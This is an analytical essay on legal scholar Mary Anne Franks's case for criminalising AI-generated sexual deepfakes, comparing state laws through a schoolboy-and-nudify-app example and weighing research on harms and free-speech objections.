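# Mary Anne Franks on regulating AI-generated sexual deepfakes

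## Franks, synthetic intimate imagery and the gaps in state law

Mary Anne Franks is an American legal scholar who has spent more than a decade drafting and promoting laws against image-based sexual abuse, which means making, sharing or threatening to share sexual images of a person without their consent. She is a law professor at George Washington University and president of the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative (CCRI), a nonprofit that campaigns against this abuse and supports its victims. Part of her work concerns synthetic intimate imagery, meaning sexual images of real, identifiable people that someone has generated or altered with software. Franks argues that these images belong in the same category of abuse as leaked private photographs, that they do harm even when nobody believes they are real, and that distributing them should be a crime.

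### From three states to fifty

Franks came to the subject through her work on real intimate photographs and recordings that former partners, hackers and others share without permission. In 2013 she drafted the first model criminal statute against distributing them, and several states used it as a template, according to George Washington University Law School's profile, *Mary Anne Franks*. She later served as reporter for a 2018 act from the Uniform Law Commission, which writes model laws for the states. The act lets victims sue.

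CCRI began its work in 2013, when only three states had criminal laws of this kind. By March 2024, when Franks testified before a House subcommittee, 48 states had them, according to her *Written Statement of Dr. Mary Anne Franks* (2024). In May 2025, in the podcast discussion *Digital Forgeries, Real Felonies* (DiResta, Franks and colleagues, 2025), she put the number at 49 and named South Carolina as the only state without one. South Carolina passed its law that month. C.A. Goldberg, a law firm that represents victims, now counts criminal laws in all 50 states and credits survivors, legislators and several advocacy groups, including CCRI.

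While the states were filling in that map, the technology moved.

### From celebrity videos to nudify apps

The word "deepfake" dates from 2017, when a Reddit user of that name used AI to put the faces of female celebrities into pornographic videos. The method used at the time typically required hundreds or thousands of pictures of the target, which helps explain why the first victims were famous. Franks told the subcommittee that by 2024 a user needed only one photograph to target an ordinary person and none to target a celebrity.

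The nudify app is the service that matters most for ordinary people. A user supplies a picture of a clothed person, and the software returns one with that person's real face on an invented nude body. The user needs no skill with images and no relationship with the victim, only a photograph of the kind most people have online. Franks therefore lists work colleagues, ex-girlfriends, neighbours and children, as well as politicians, among those at risk.

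In 2024, Franks described dozens of new apps and web services appearing every month and producing tens of thousands of images a week, with search engines listing the host sites near the top of their results. She relied on press investigations from the preceding months. MultiState's *State Laws on Nonconsensual Explicit Deepfakes* (2026) cites a count of 113,000 uploads to 35 specialist websites in the first nine months of 2023, 54% more than in all of 2022. That is roughly 3,000 a week, well below Franks's figure, but the count excludes images that users kept to themselves or shared in private messages.

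More recent research has looked at the people who make the images. University of Florida's *Tracing the online networks behind AI-generated nude images*, published in October 2026, describes a study of 282,154 posts on the message board 4chan and 78,308 submissions to Reddit, made over less than six months between June and November 2025. The researchers found that experienced members coached newcomers until they could make images themselves. These figures are counts of posts, so they neither confirm nor correct Franks's estimate of how many images the apps produce.

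There is little dispute about who is targeted. Franks said that women and girls are disproportionately affected, and Bailie (2026), in *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, a briefing for the Northern Ireland Assembly, attributes a significant rise in sexual deepfakes of women and girls to nudify apps. Franks also argued that although some makers want money, some resent being rejected and some want their friends' admiration, all of them refuse to see women and girls as full and equal persons. That explanation is an interpretation, which a count of victims cannot establish.

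### The trouble with "revenge porn" and "deepfake"

Franks and CCRI avoid both popular names for this abuse. "Revenge porn" suggests a motive that is often absent. *Automating Harm* (McRho, 2026) reviews surveys of people who had shared intimate images and finds that they mostly mentioned social rewards, amusement or gossip, and very few mentioned revenge. The phrase "revenge porn" also implies that the victim did something to provoke the abuse, and it groups the images with pornography that people make willingly.

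The objection matters in practice because a legislator who pictures a vengeful ex-boyfriend may write revenge into the statute, as Hawaii did. Its law on synthetic images, quoted by Williams (2024) in *US States Struggle to Define "Deepfakes" and Related Terms*, applies to disclosure with intent to do substantial harm or "as an act of revenge or retribution".

CCRI objects to "deepfake" because it tries not to adopt vocabulary that perpetrators coined. Franks told DiResta and colleagues that she had never been comfortable with a term named after the user who "kind of created this problem". CCRI proposed "digital forgery" in 2019, and Congress has since adopted it, although Williams found the full phrase "sexually explicit digital forgeries" in no state law as of September 2024. But a forgery is something that could pass for the real thing, so the term fits a convincing fake better than a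 crude one, and state legislators have split over whether a fake has to be convincing.

### What the statutes cover

Laws written for authentic images tend not to cover nudified photographs because the naked body is not the victim's. The anti-sexual-violence organisation RAINN makes this point about fakes that join a real face to computer-generated genitals. California's older provision, which C.A. Goldberg reproduces, shows a second obstacle. It applies only where the people involved understood that the image would stay private, or where the distributor recorded it without authorisation or took it from the victim's accounts or property. Nobody could have agreed to keep a nudified school portrait private before an app produced it, and the original portrait may have been on public display for years.

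Virginia was the first state to address the problem, extending its existing law to synthetic images in 2019. Other states followed, but they defined the wrong in different ways.

Some state laws cover only realistic images. California requires that a reasonable person would believe the image is authentic, and Minnesota Statutes (2024) require a realistic depiction. These requirements keep obvious parody out of court, but, as Williams notes, they may also exclude victims of images that are crudely made or labeled as fake.

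Legislators also disagree about intent. Washington and Iowa made publication an offence regardless of motive, whereas Georgia's law applies only where the posting amounts to harassment or causes financial loss. Survivors' advocates see a loophole in laws like Georgia's, because a defendant can say he meant no harm. Some defendants may be telling the truth. Williams points to reporting, much of it from South Korea, in which people who make deepfakes say they admire the women they depict.

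States also differ on whether creating an image is itself an offence. Arkansas punishes anyone who knowingly creates or distributes one, while Minnesota's offence requires dissemination. Bailie finds the same division internationally. Many jurisdictions punish distribution, and a smaller but growing number punish creation. England and Wales made it an offence in 2025 to intentionally create an intimate image of someone without consent.

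Finally, victims in some states cannot sue and must rely on a prosecutor to act. Illinois began in 2023 with a right to sue but no criminal penalty. Minnesota has both civil and criminal remedies, and the civil claim in Minnesota Statutes (2025) covers dissemination by someone who knew the person depicted had not consented.

### One picture under three laws

Suppose a boy copies a classmate's holiday photo from her social media page, uses a nudify app to turn it into a realistic nude, and shows it to three friends on his phone. He does not send the file to anyone. He thinks it is funny and hopes she never finds out.

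In Texas he commits an offence by making the image, even if his friends never see it. The Texas Penal Code's *Unlawful Production or Distribution of Certain Sexually Explicit Media* (2025) covers anyone who knowingly produces or electronically distributes such an image without effective consent, which requires a written agreement signed by the person depicted. The prosecutor need not prove that he meant to hurt her, and a caption saying the picture is fake would not help him. The offence is a misdemeanour, or a felony if the girl is under 18. He could escape liability only if the picture fell outside the statute's definition, but it meets that definition because a reasonable person could not distinguish it from an authentic image.

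Virginia's law is much more lenient towards the boy. The Code of Virginia's *Unlawful dissemination or sale of images of another; penalty*, in its text of August 2026, does not require the image to look realistic, as long as the girl is recognisable. But the section does not cover making an image. A court would have to decide whether passing a phone around counts as dissemination, and the prosecutor would have to show that the boy acted maliciously and with intent to coerce, harass or intimidate. If he wanted to make his friends laugh and took care that the girl should not find out, he has a fair defence.

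California requires that he both create the image and distribute it, which raises the question about the phone again. He must also have known, or had reason to know, that distribution would cause serious emotional distress, and she must actually suffer it. If she never finds out, that last element is missing. The provision also does not apply if he is under 18, which excludes most high-school cases.

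The girl's own age matters too. American law treats sexually explicit imagery of minors separately, as child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and prosecutors may be able to use CSAM law if she is a minor. Public Citizen's *Tracker*, a table the consumer group last updated in October 2025, lists additional laws for minors in all three states.

A lawsuit could end differently from a prosecution. Texas gave victims a right to sue in 2025, but the Texas Legislature's *Relating to criminal and civil liability related to sexually explicit media* requires proof of intent to harm in a civil claim. The boy could therefore be guilty of the crime and still defeat her lawsuit. In Virginia, the state code's *Civil action for unlawful creation of image of another* (2020) lets her sue over anything the criminal section prohibits, whether or not he is charged. *New Tort Law in Virginia* (2025), by the law firm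 Pender & Coward, describes this remedy as available. She would face the same argument about malice in a Virginia lawsuit. California has had a civil remedy for synthetic images since 2019.

These answers can change quickly. In September 2024, Williams judged that a young woman whose profile picture someone had turned into an explicit image would probably have recourse in California but not in Texas. Texas law then covered only videos made with intent to deceive. An amendment in force since September 2025 removed both limits, and Texas criminal law is now stricter than California's in a case like the boy's.

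### What has changed since 2024

Two counts of state laws are easy to confuse because both have stood at 48. The count for authentic intimate images was 48 in March 2024 and is now 50. The count for synthetic images rose from 32 to 45 between January and July 2025 and reached 46 by January 2026, according to Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019* (2026). Ryan (2026) reports the latest figure, 48 in July 2026, in *49 states have passed at least one deepfake law since 2019*. Ballotpedia's *Forty-eight States Now Have Laws Addressing Sexually Explicit Deepfakes* (2026) lists Ohio and New Mexico as the two states without such laws.

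The 48 include states whose laws deal only with CSAM. Ryan counts 36 that have legislated for both minors and adults. Public Citizen instead sorts the laws by whom they protect, and its table shows statutes covering people of any age in 44 states and only minors in Mississippi and West Virginia. Both methods count Virginia and Texas as one state each, although their laws would treat the boy with the phone differently.

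When Franks testified in 2024, she complained that only a handful of states had acted on synthetic intimate images, that their laws varied widely in definition and scope, and that Congress had not made it a crime to distribute even real ones without consent. Nearly all states have since acted on synthetic images. In May 2025, the Take It Down Act made it a federal crime to publish or threaten to publish intimate images, real or synthetic, without consent. Franks also warned that many victims lack the money and time for civil suits, and a new right to sue does not change that.

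State laws still vary, as she described. WashU Law's *Explicit Images* notes that the federal act does not displace them. Because the act targets publication and threats, only state law can reach a person who makes an image and keeps it, and many states still have no law that does. Proof of malice remains an obstacle in Virginia, as does the offender's age in California. Minnesota has tried to intervene before images are made by banning nudify tools themselves. Longworth (2026) reports in *Minnesota's AI nudification ban remains in effect after legal challenge from xAI* that the law was still in effect in September 2026.

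Better drafting will not solve the whole problem, because the forum users in the Florida study often knew that the law prohibited what they were doing and did it anyway. The researchers started work soon after the Take It Down Act became law and saw no sign that it had deterred the posters on 4chan.

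## Why Franks says a fake image can harm as a real one does

In a written statement submitted for the record of the House subcommittee's hearing in March 2024, Franks called the harm from synthetic intimate imagery "virtually indistinguishable" from the harm that authentic images cause, which is a reason for the law to treat the two alike. Lawmakers have not always agreed. England and Wales left fakes out of their intimate-image laws until 2023 on the ground that they were less harmful, according to *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* (Flynn, Powell and colleagues, 2025).

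### The injuries on her list

Franks says a fake can cause extreme distress that can lead to self-harm and suicide, physical danger from stalking and harassment, and financial, professional and reputational ruin. She adds that blackmailers use fakes to extort real sexual images from the people depicted, including children. Another harm she lists could come only from fakes, since it occurs when police and victim support services investigate graphic images of child abuse and then discover that no actual child appears in them.

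Several of these injuries come up in interviews Flynn and colleagues conducted in Australia in June 2024 with 15 victims and 10 perpetrators. One woman was at work when people began messaging her about an account opened in her name on OnlyFans, a subscription site known for sexual content. The account mixed her own pictures with pictures of her face on another woman's naked body. A man who had been involved with an employee described sending sexual fakes of her to WhatsApp groups at their workplace and to a group that included her adult daughter. Four victims described extortion by people they had met online. One of them refused to pay, and the blackmailer sent the images to at least one of his Facebook friends.

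So fakes can cause the kinds of trouble Franks describes, but a sample of 25 people found through a recruitment company is not enough to establish how often they do. The article also concentrates on the forms of abuse and the motives behind it. It does not measure self-harm or compare the victims' injuries with those of people whose real photographs had leaked.

### Deception and exposure

Franks gives two arguments that a fake image can harm as a real one does, and they lead to different conclusions. The first is that viewers believe the fake, or come to believe it once the label marking it as fake is gone, and treat the victim as they would if it were real. The second is that the victim feels stripped and humiliated even if nobody is fooled.

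In the earlier example, a boy nudifies a classmate's holiday photo and shows it to three friends. If the friends think the picture is real, they will believe she posed naked, and they may tell others. She is then in nearly the same position as a girl whose private photograph has leaked. If they watched him run the app, they know the picture is fake, but Franks would still say he had harmed her, because of how she will feel when she learns what they were looking at.

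The harm is independent of authenticity only under the exposure argument. Under the deception argument, it depends on whether the image looks authentic, so a crude or obvious fake should do less damage than a convincing one. A legislator persuaded only by the deception argument could reasonably write a law like California's, which requires realism, while one persuaded by the exposure argument would have little reason to require realism.

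Neither argument fits the case in which the friends know the picture is fake and the girl never hears about it. Franks also describes a "dignitary" harm, in which people hijack someone's image and identity for entertainment. One can think that wrong whether or not the victim knows, but it is a different kind of claim from one about distress, stalking and lost jobs.

### Whether labels help

Franks doubts that labeling deepfakes as fake helps much. She points out that visitors to many specialist sites, such as MrDeepFakes, can already tell from the site's name that the videos are fake. She also argues that labels disappear as images spread, and that telling people something is false may not stop them from remembering it as true.

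For that last point she relies on research into the "illusory truth effect", people's tendency to rate a claim as truer if they have met it before. Franks and Waldman (2019), in *Sex, Lies, and Videotape*, an essay on deepfakes and free speech, cite the main experiments. In 1977 Lynn Hasher and colleagues had students rate plausible statements on three occasions, two weeks apart. The ratings rose for repeated statements, whether true or false. In 2015 Lisa Fazio and colleagues found that repetition could sway even people who knew the right answer. Franks and Waldman also mention studies in which people were more likely to accept false headlines after seeing them more than once.

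This research concerned factual statements and news headlines. It did not test whether people who see a nude labelled as fake later remember it as genuine. That might well happen, since someone who repeatedly sees a picture of a colleague may remember the body and forget the label. But rating a trivia statement as more likely to be true is very different from believing that a colleague posed naked. The effect also depends on repetition, so it is more relevant to an image that goes viral than to one a few friends see once.

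The simpler point about lost labels is stronger, and it doesn't rely on psychological claims. Anyone can crop out a caption or copy a file from a site that labels its contents as fake, and the next viewer sees only the picture and may not realize it is fake. Umbach, Henry and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery*, review studies in which people made mistakes identifying deepfake photos, videos and audio. They also suggest that people may grow more suspicious of explicit images in general as deepfakes become more familiar. If so, more people will believe a victim who says "that isn't me," and the deception argument will weaken over time.

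The exposure argument would still hold if the public became more sceptical of such images. The victim already knows the image is fake, so other people's scepticism does not help her if her distress comes from having them look at it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) similarly says that identifying an intimate image as AI-generated, as labelling tools do, does not necessarily prevent the harm.

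### What victims have reported

Franks's evidence for the exposure argument is thin. For the "virtually indistinguishable" sentence, she cites her own 2017 article on "revenge porn", which dealt with authentic images. She also writes that people depicted in deepfakes feel "exposed, humiliated, and alienated from their bodies" whether or not the deepfakes are labeled, but she cites nothing for this.

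*Violation of my body* (Brigham, Wei and colleagues, 2024) summarises studies that link image-based sexual abuse to post-traumatic stress disorder, anxiety and depression, but most researchers in this field have studied unedited images. Anyone who applies their findings to fakes assumes that fake images harm people as real ones do, which is what Franks needs to prove.

Creatives Unite's commentary *How AI-generated sexual images cause real harm* compares a person's distress at a sexual picture of herself that she knows is fake to the unease that lingers after a horror film. Philosophers call such emotions "recalcitrant" because they persist despite what a person believes. A nudified picture starts from a real photograph, so it looks like the victim's own body, and people identify strongly with how they appear online. Horror film viewers, by contrast, choose to watch and do not have classmates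 looking at their bodies on the screen. These differences answer a sceptic who argues that a fake picture does no serious injury because nobody thinks a horror film does.

Victims' accounts fit this explanation. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025), a review of harms to children, describes reports of humiliation, violation, anxiety and loss of control even when the material is entirely synthetic. The Australian interviews are harder to interpret. One woman said the fakes of her "did look very much like me", and others found that relatives or friends had received the images. Their distress may have come from exposure, from the fear that people believed the images were real, or from both.

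Some victims also played the abuse down. One called it "a very stupid joke that went too far", and two pointed out that the person responsible had never hurt them physically. Flynn and colleagues suggest that victims may minimise the harm in order to cope. That is plausible, but it makes Franks's claim hard to test. If researchers treat both distress and its absence as consistent with harm, no interview could count against her claim.

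One perpetrator, whom the researchers call Idris, made a version of the deception argument. He thought a fake was harmful when someone made it seem real and circulated it to damage a reputation, and harmless when it was clearly a joke. He had an obvious interest in saying so, and he had also made sexual images of a male friend whom others were teasing for "acting a bit gay". A joke of that kind can humiliate its target even if nobody believes the image is real.

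Researchers could test Franks's comparison directly by asking victims of real and fake images the same questions about health, work and safety, and by separating the fakes that viewers believed from those they did not. They had not done this when Flynn and colleagues wrote in 2025 of a "dearth" of research on how sexual deepfakes affect victims.

### What the public believes

Surveys of the general public are much larger. They measure opinions about harm, which may overstate or understate it, but they show whether people think a sexual image is excusable because it is fake.

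Kugler and Pace (2021), in *Deepfake Privacy*, came closest to testing Franks's view of labels. They asked a representative sample of American adults to judge deepfake videos, some of them labeled as fictional. The label made people substantially more forgiving of non-sexual videos but did not make pornographic ones seem less wrong. In a follow-up study, participants judged making and sharing deepfake pornography to be as harmful as sharing authentic images without consent, and slightly more blameworthy. Kugler later said that roughly 90% of Americans in the research wanted a prohibition, according to The Politic's 2026 article *Undressed by Algorithm*.

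Umbach and colleagues found a difference in the other direction when they surveyed 16,693 adults in ten countries in 2023. Respondents rated whether various acts should be crimes, from −2 (definitely not) to 2 (definitely). Posting or sending authentic images without consent scored 0.27 points higher than sharing a deepfake of an ordinary person, or about a third of a standard deviation. Filming or photographing someone without consent scored 0.56 points higher than making a deepfake. All of these acts still fell on the criminal side of the scale, and respondents in every country strongly rejected the idea that people shouldn't get upset about a deepfake of themselves.

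Both results can be right. Kugler and Pace asked Americans about harm and blame, while Umbach and colleagues asked people in ten countries about criminal law. A person may think two acts are equally hurtful but hesitate to make both crimes. Still, the larger survey is evidence that the public sees some difference between the two acts.

Brigham and colleagues asked 315 Americans to imagine that someone had made a synthetic video of them and that they were unaware it existed, which removes distress from the scenario. Even in the sexual scenario respondents minded least, in which an intimate partner made the video for his or her own pleasure, 82% found it unacceptable. One respondent called a sexual fake "a violation of my body", while another thought that a video nobody shared did no harm. 140 of 153 respondents said that sharing images privately without consent was totally unacceptable, for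 synthetic and authentic images alike.

This suggests that many people think these images are wrong apart from any suffering they cause, which is close to Franks's idea of dignitary harm. The finding does not measure how much victims suffer. *It's still abuse* (Henry, Umbach and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 7,231 people in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States and found strong condemnation overall, but views varied with who the target was and how the perpetrator used the image.

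Franks now distinguishes real images from fake ones in one respect. She told The Politic that the law can protect real information on privacy grounds, but that for false information "we need a different theory". A leak reveals something true that the victim had kept to herself or shared with one person, while a fake shows something false about her, so the injuries could differ in kind even if they were equally severe.

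### Women as targets

Most of the fakes researchers find online depict women. The *International AI Safety Report* cites a study in which female entertainers made up 99% of the targets on deepfake pornography sites. It also notes that abusive partners increasingly use sexual deepfakes, mainly against women.

In the ten-country survey, 2.2% of respondents said that someone had made, shared or threatened to share a deepfake of them, and men were about twice as likely as women to report a threat. Umbach and colleagues offer several possible explanations: extortionists often target men and may never publish the images, famous women rarely answer surveys, and many victims do not know that a fake exists. The survey counted only videos, so it missed the still pictures that nudify apps produce. Flynn and colleagues describe an earlier survey of 6,109 people in Australia, New Zealand and the United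 Kingdom that included any digitally altered sexual image. Over 14% of respondents reported being targeted.

The same image may harm a woman more than a man. Döring and Le (2026) argue that a fabricated picture triggers an existing sexual double standard, so that people shame and ostracise a woman but would hardly react to a similar picture of a man. This would help explain how a fake can damage a reputation even when viewers doubt that it is real. But Döring and Le go too far in saying that these mechanisms have no equivalent for male targets. Some of the Australian perpetrators made fakes of male friends having sex with men, and the joke depended on the stigma against gay sex.

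Eaton et al. (2025) showed nearly 2,000 adults in three countries sexual deepfakes that differed only in the victim's gender and race. Participants judged female victims to be more harmed than male victims, according to Eaton's summary in Briefly's *When Deepfakes Harm, Some Victims Are Taken Less Seriously*. This finding is also about perception, and it could mean that people underestimate the harm to men.

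Putting a woman's face on an existing pornographic video also victimizes the performer whose body it shows. The performer did not agree to that use either, and the footage of their body is real. Döring and Le point out that research and public debate have largely ignored these performers.

### Cases in schools

Every day, pupils meet people who have seen the picture. Francesca Mani, a teenager, was one of the first to speak publicly, saying at a press conference that she had felt "sad and helpless". In the following months, similar cases came to light in Beverly Hills, California; Issaquah, Washington; and Aledo, Texas, according to Tech Policy Press' *Minors Are on the Frontlines of the Sexual Deepfake Epidemic*.

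The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights nonprofit, surveyed American high-school students, parents and teachers in the summer of 2024 to find out how common such cases were (Laird, Dwyer and Woelfel, 2024, *In Deep Trouble*). Fifteen per cent of students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school in the previous year, and 31% had heard of an authentic image. CDT estimated that 2.3 million students had heard of a deepfake, which is not a count of victims. Among students who knew of such images, 51% had heard of more cases involving girls and 14% had heard of more involving boys. Among teachers who knew of a deepfake at their school, 43% said it depicted a member of staff.

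CDT also asked about Franks's comparison, and 83% of students agreed that sharing a deepfake is as damaging to the person depicted as sharing a real image. Sixty-three per cent agreed strongly. Seventy-two per cent of teachers and 63% of parents considered the two equally harmful. The students were responding to a statement that the two are equally damaging, and that kind of wording tends to raise agreement. Laird and colleagues also define deepfakes as images that seem real, so the answers cannot show what students think of a picture that everyone knows is fake.

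Another American survey, *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025) by the child-safety nonprofit Thorn, found that 84% of the teenagers and young adults surveyed recognised that deepfake nudes harm the people in them. Thorn describes its findings as preliminary.

Synthetic images can prolong the harm that real ones began for children whose abusers photographed them. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* describes people using AI tools to make new sexual images of known victims, including children who have since escaped the abuse. The fakes may distort some victims' own memories of what happened, a harm with no obvious counterpart when the fake is a nudified holiday photo.

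Schools had done little to help by 2024. Only 13% of students told CDT their school had explained that sharing a deepfake hurts the person depicted, and 10% said their school had provided resources to help victims get counselling. Kristin Woelfel, one of the researchers, told The Politic that a later CDT survey found modest improvement in the resources available to victims.

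## The crime Franks proposes and the free speech objections

In her 2024 statement to the House subcommittee, Franks proposed minimum requirements for a federal law on synthetic intimate imagery. The law should punish the intentional distribution of sexually explicit, photo-realistic material that appears to show a real, identifiable person, without that person's consent, and it should let that person sue. Labeling the image as fake or disclosing that the person had not consented would not protect the distributor.

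### What a prosecutor would have to prove

The word "intentional" applies to the distribution, so a prosecutor would have to show that the defendant meant to pass the image on, but not that he meant to hurt anyone. This would remove the defence, available in Virginia, that the defendant acted without malice.

Franks says a good law has to specify the required mental state, but she does not settle whether the defendant must also know that the person depicted did not consent. This matters most for people who repost pictures, who may mistake a fake for a photograph that its subject chose to publish.

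The offence would cover only explicit, photo-realistic images, so it would exclude cartoons and written sexual fantasies about a colleague. The image must also appear to show an identifiable person, which excludes AI-generated nudes of people who do not exist.

The boy who nudified his classmate's holiday photo could dispute little except whether he "distributed" the image. If showing it to three friends on his phone counts, he is guilty, even though he thought it was funny and hoped she would never find out. Keeping it to himself would not have been a crime under this minimum. But Franks would go further, and she praised a bill that also covered making and possessing such images.

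### Why she wants prosecutions as well as lawsuits

Franks supports lawsuits but thinks they come too late. A court can award damages and order someone to take an image down, but copies may survive elsewhere, and many victims cannot afford to sue. She therefore gives priority to deterrence, and she thinks people fear jail more than the "remote and abstract possibility of being sued". Another advantage of a federal criminal law is that platforms cannot use Section 230 as a defence to charges under it.

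Her main evidence on deterrence is a national survey that CCRI published in 2017. Respondents who admitted sharing intimate images without consent were asked which of more than a dozen factors might have stopped them. Sixty per cent indicated that harsh criminal penalties would have been the most effective deterrent.

That figure is weak support for a new crime. Franks does not say how many people the percentage is based on. The respondents chose to report their own misconduct in an online survey and were guessing what would have changed their minds. CCRI, which ran the survey, was already campaigning for criminal laws. The survey also predates nudify apps, and a teenager who uses one as a joke may not weigh the risks the way a man who leaks his ex-girlfriend's photographs does.

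Franks concedes part of this in a footnote, quoting her own earlier article. She writes that solid evidence that criminal laws deter is "hard to come by" because nobody can easily tell why people do not commit crimes. She adds that the certainty of punishment matters more than its severity. If so, the survey measured the wrong thing, since the 60% endorsed harshness. A long maximum sentence will do little to deter people who don't expect to be caught, and the forum users in the Florida study often knew they were breaking the law.

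### A theory for false images

Laws against sharing authentic images are based on privacy. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), a legal analysis written for Congress, the highest courts of six states (Illinois, Indiana, Minnesota, Nebraska, Texas and Vermont) have upheld such laws against free speech challenges, though one did so in a non-binding opinion. Most of those courts applied strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that a law is the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest. The laws survived partly because they made exceptions where the person depicted had no reasonable expectation of privacy.

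Because a nudified photograph doesn't disclose a private fact, it requires the "different theory" that Franks mentioned to The Politic. In her 2024 statement, she looks for that theory in older law and sorts the precedents by whether they require the audience to believe the falsehood.

For deepfakes that people believe are real, Franks cites defamation and fraud, along with the crimes of impersonation, counterfeiting and forgery. Courts have long allowed governments to punish all of these. They fit cases where someone passes off a convincing fake as real, such as by sending an image to a woman's employer as a genuine photograph.

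*United States v. Alvarez* (2012) complicates the comparison. Xavier Alvarez had falsely claimed at a public meeting to hold the Medal of Honor, and Congress had made that lie a crime. The Supreme Court struck the law down. The lead opinion rejected the idea that false statements lose First Amendment protection merely because they are false, and it distinguished fraud and defamation, where a falsehood causes a legally recognised harm. A sexual fake has an identifiable victim, unlike Alvarez's lie, so the offence Franks proposes is much easier to defend than the law he broke. But her minimum does not require a prosecutor to prove harm. She would say that distributing such an image is harmful in itself, but a judge who found too little evidence for that could ask for more.

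Defamation and forgery are also little help against a fake labelled as one, because the distributor makes no false claim. Franks herself says that false expression nobody is likely to mistake for reality, such as parody, has considerable constitutional protection. To punish labelled fakes, she needs precedents that do not depend on anyone believing the fake is real, and she offers two.

One is false light, a civil claim for publicity that misrepresents a person in a highly offensive way. It is a poor fit because someone who publishes an image with a clear statement that it is fake may not have placed its subject in a false light. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the Supreme Court refused to let Falwell, a famous preacher, recover damages for emotional distress over a mock advertisement about him having sex with his mother, because no reasonable reader would have taken it as fact.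 The case shows that humiliation alone has not always been enough to win damages. It does not decide what happens to a private woman in a photo-realistic nude, since Falwell was a public figure and the advertisement was a written joke.

Her other precedent, the federal ban on "morphed" child pornography, is better. Morphed images put a real child's face on an adult's body. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on sexual images that only appeared to show children, because no child had been involved in making them. The challengers had not contested the ban on morphed images, and the Court remarked that those images affect the interests of real children.

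### What the recent cases add

Courts still distinguish between real and invented children. *United States v. Anderegg*, a federal appeals court opinion by Judge Lee (2026), concerns a software engineer who allegedly used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make photo-realistic sexual images of young children. The government conceded that the images showed no actual child. A district court dismissed the charge of possessing them, and the appeals court upheld the dismissal. It reasoned that the Supreme Court had protected the possession of obscene material at home in 1969 and had rejected very similar government arguments about virtual images in *Free Speech Coalition*. Anderegg still faces charges of producing the images, distributing them and sending them to a minor.

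Lee admitted to "some concerns" about where the Supreme Court had drawn its lines but said a lower court could not move them. Calvert (2026) argues in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must* that the Supreme Court now needs to clarify the law.

Prosecutors have had more success in cases about altered pictures. In September 2026 a Georgia man who had stocked drink machines in schools received 40 years in prison for using AI to turn images of minors into CSAM. Officials said there were more than 150 victims (Croft, 2026, *Man sentenced after using AI to make sexual images of minors*). The same month a federal court in Utah sentenced a man to five years in prison over digitally altered CSAM on his phone (Justice Department, 2026, *Washington County Man Sentenced to Five Years’ Imprisonment*).

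*Anderegg* does not undermine Franks's minimum offence, which requires an identifiable person and deals with distribution. It is a bigger problem for any law that would punish people for keeping synthetic images of adults at home. The morphing cases support her central point that using a real person's face can justify punishment even if nobody thinks the scene took place. But those cases rest on the government's special power to protect children, and judges need not extend that power to adults.

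Franks says a digital forgery law must fit within an established exception to the First Amendment, but that test may be stricter than necessary. Most of the state courts that upheld laws on authentic images applied strict scrutiny and found the laws narrow and the state's interest compelling. A narrow law on synthetic images could survive in the same way, without having to qualify as a kind of defamation law.

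### If belief does not matter, why photo-realism?

Franks argues that a fake hurts its victim whether or not anyone believes it, but she would punish only photo-realistic fakes. If the injury is exposure, a crude cut-and-paste nude pinned up in a school corridor could cause it too.

The two positions are compatible, but only just. Photo-realism depends on how an image looks, not on whether a viewer believes it is real. A nude labelled "AI-generated" can be photo-realistic, and it remains so if someone crops the label off. The requirement therefore limits the offence to images that could deceive a later viewer, but the prosecutor doesn't have to find somebody who was deceived. Like the realism tests in some state laws, it also excludes obvious parody, which makes the offence easier to defend, but it doesn't protect victims of crude fakes.

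Franks doesn't explain why her proposed offence should exclude those victims, whose distress may be just as great. The most likely reason is constitutional caution, which is respectable, but it means the offence doesn't cover all the harm she describes.

### The civil libertarian case and her answer

Civil libertarians worry about what else a law against sexual deepfakes might cover and who will enforce it, though they do not generally defend the deepfakes themselves. In their 2019 essay, Franks and Waldman reduce the civil libertarian tradition to three claims: open debate eventually brings out the truth, people should answer harmful speech with more speech, and even modest restrictions end up silencing minorities and dissidents.

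History lends some support to the last of these. The essay recounts how American officials used obscenity rules to keep gay literature out of the mail, and how a school set aside its constitutional concerns when pupils protested against the Vietnam War. A vague statute lets a prosecutor choose whom to charge. People who cannot predict what is illegal may also stop publishing things that are legal, which is why courts strike down laws for overbreadth, meaning that they forbid a substantial amount of protected speech along with the speech they can lawfully forbid.

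The same worry arises over laws against tools. Masnick (2026), in *nudify*, a collection of posts on the technology blog Techdirt, says nudify apps are bad and people should shun their users, but he calls Minnesota's ban on the technology "ridiculously overbroad". Someone can accept everything Franks says about harm and still object to the wording of a particular law.

Franks and Waldman reply that deliberate deception damages the search for truth and that corrections often fail. Taken as a general rule, this argument would also justify punishing political lies, which deceive people and are hard to correct too. Few people would want prosecutors to decide which of those lies to punish. The argument also doesn't apply to a fake that everyone knows is fake.

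Franks and Waldman's answer on counterspeech is much better. A woman can deny that she posed for a picture, but she can't argue people into unseeing it, even if it is labelled as fake. They compare a deepfake to the publication of someone's home address, which isn't an idea that anyone could refute.

On silencing, they argue that leaving abuse alone is also a choice about who gets to speak, because women who fear fakes may take down their photographs or withdraw from public life. They also say that the misuse of past speech laws doesn't show that a careful one is impossible, just as the use of criminal law to subjugate women isn't a reason not to criminalise rape. The analogy defeats a blanket refusal to legislate, but it doesn't show whether a given clause is careful enough. The record of misuse that civil libertarians cite is useful evidence on that question.

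Franks returned to the silencing argument in 2026, comparing the internet to the workplace. She told The Politic that when women entered offices dominated by men, they faced pornographic pictures on the walls, unwanted touching and constant belittling, which made it harder to stay. She thinks women online now face the same pressure to leave. She says a civil liberties approach focuses on whether a speaker is free to speak, while a civil rights approach focuses on what the speech does to groups who have long been excluded.

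The comparison explains why an image can work as a threat even when it contains no claim to rebut. It is less useful as a model for legislation, because employment law holds employers responsible for conditions where people have to work, whereas a criminal statute applies to everyone who posts anything anywhere. Franks also gives no figure for how many women have gone quiet because of fakes.

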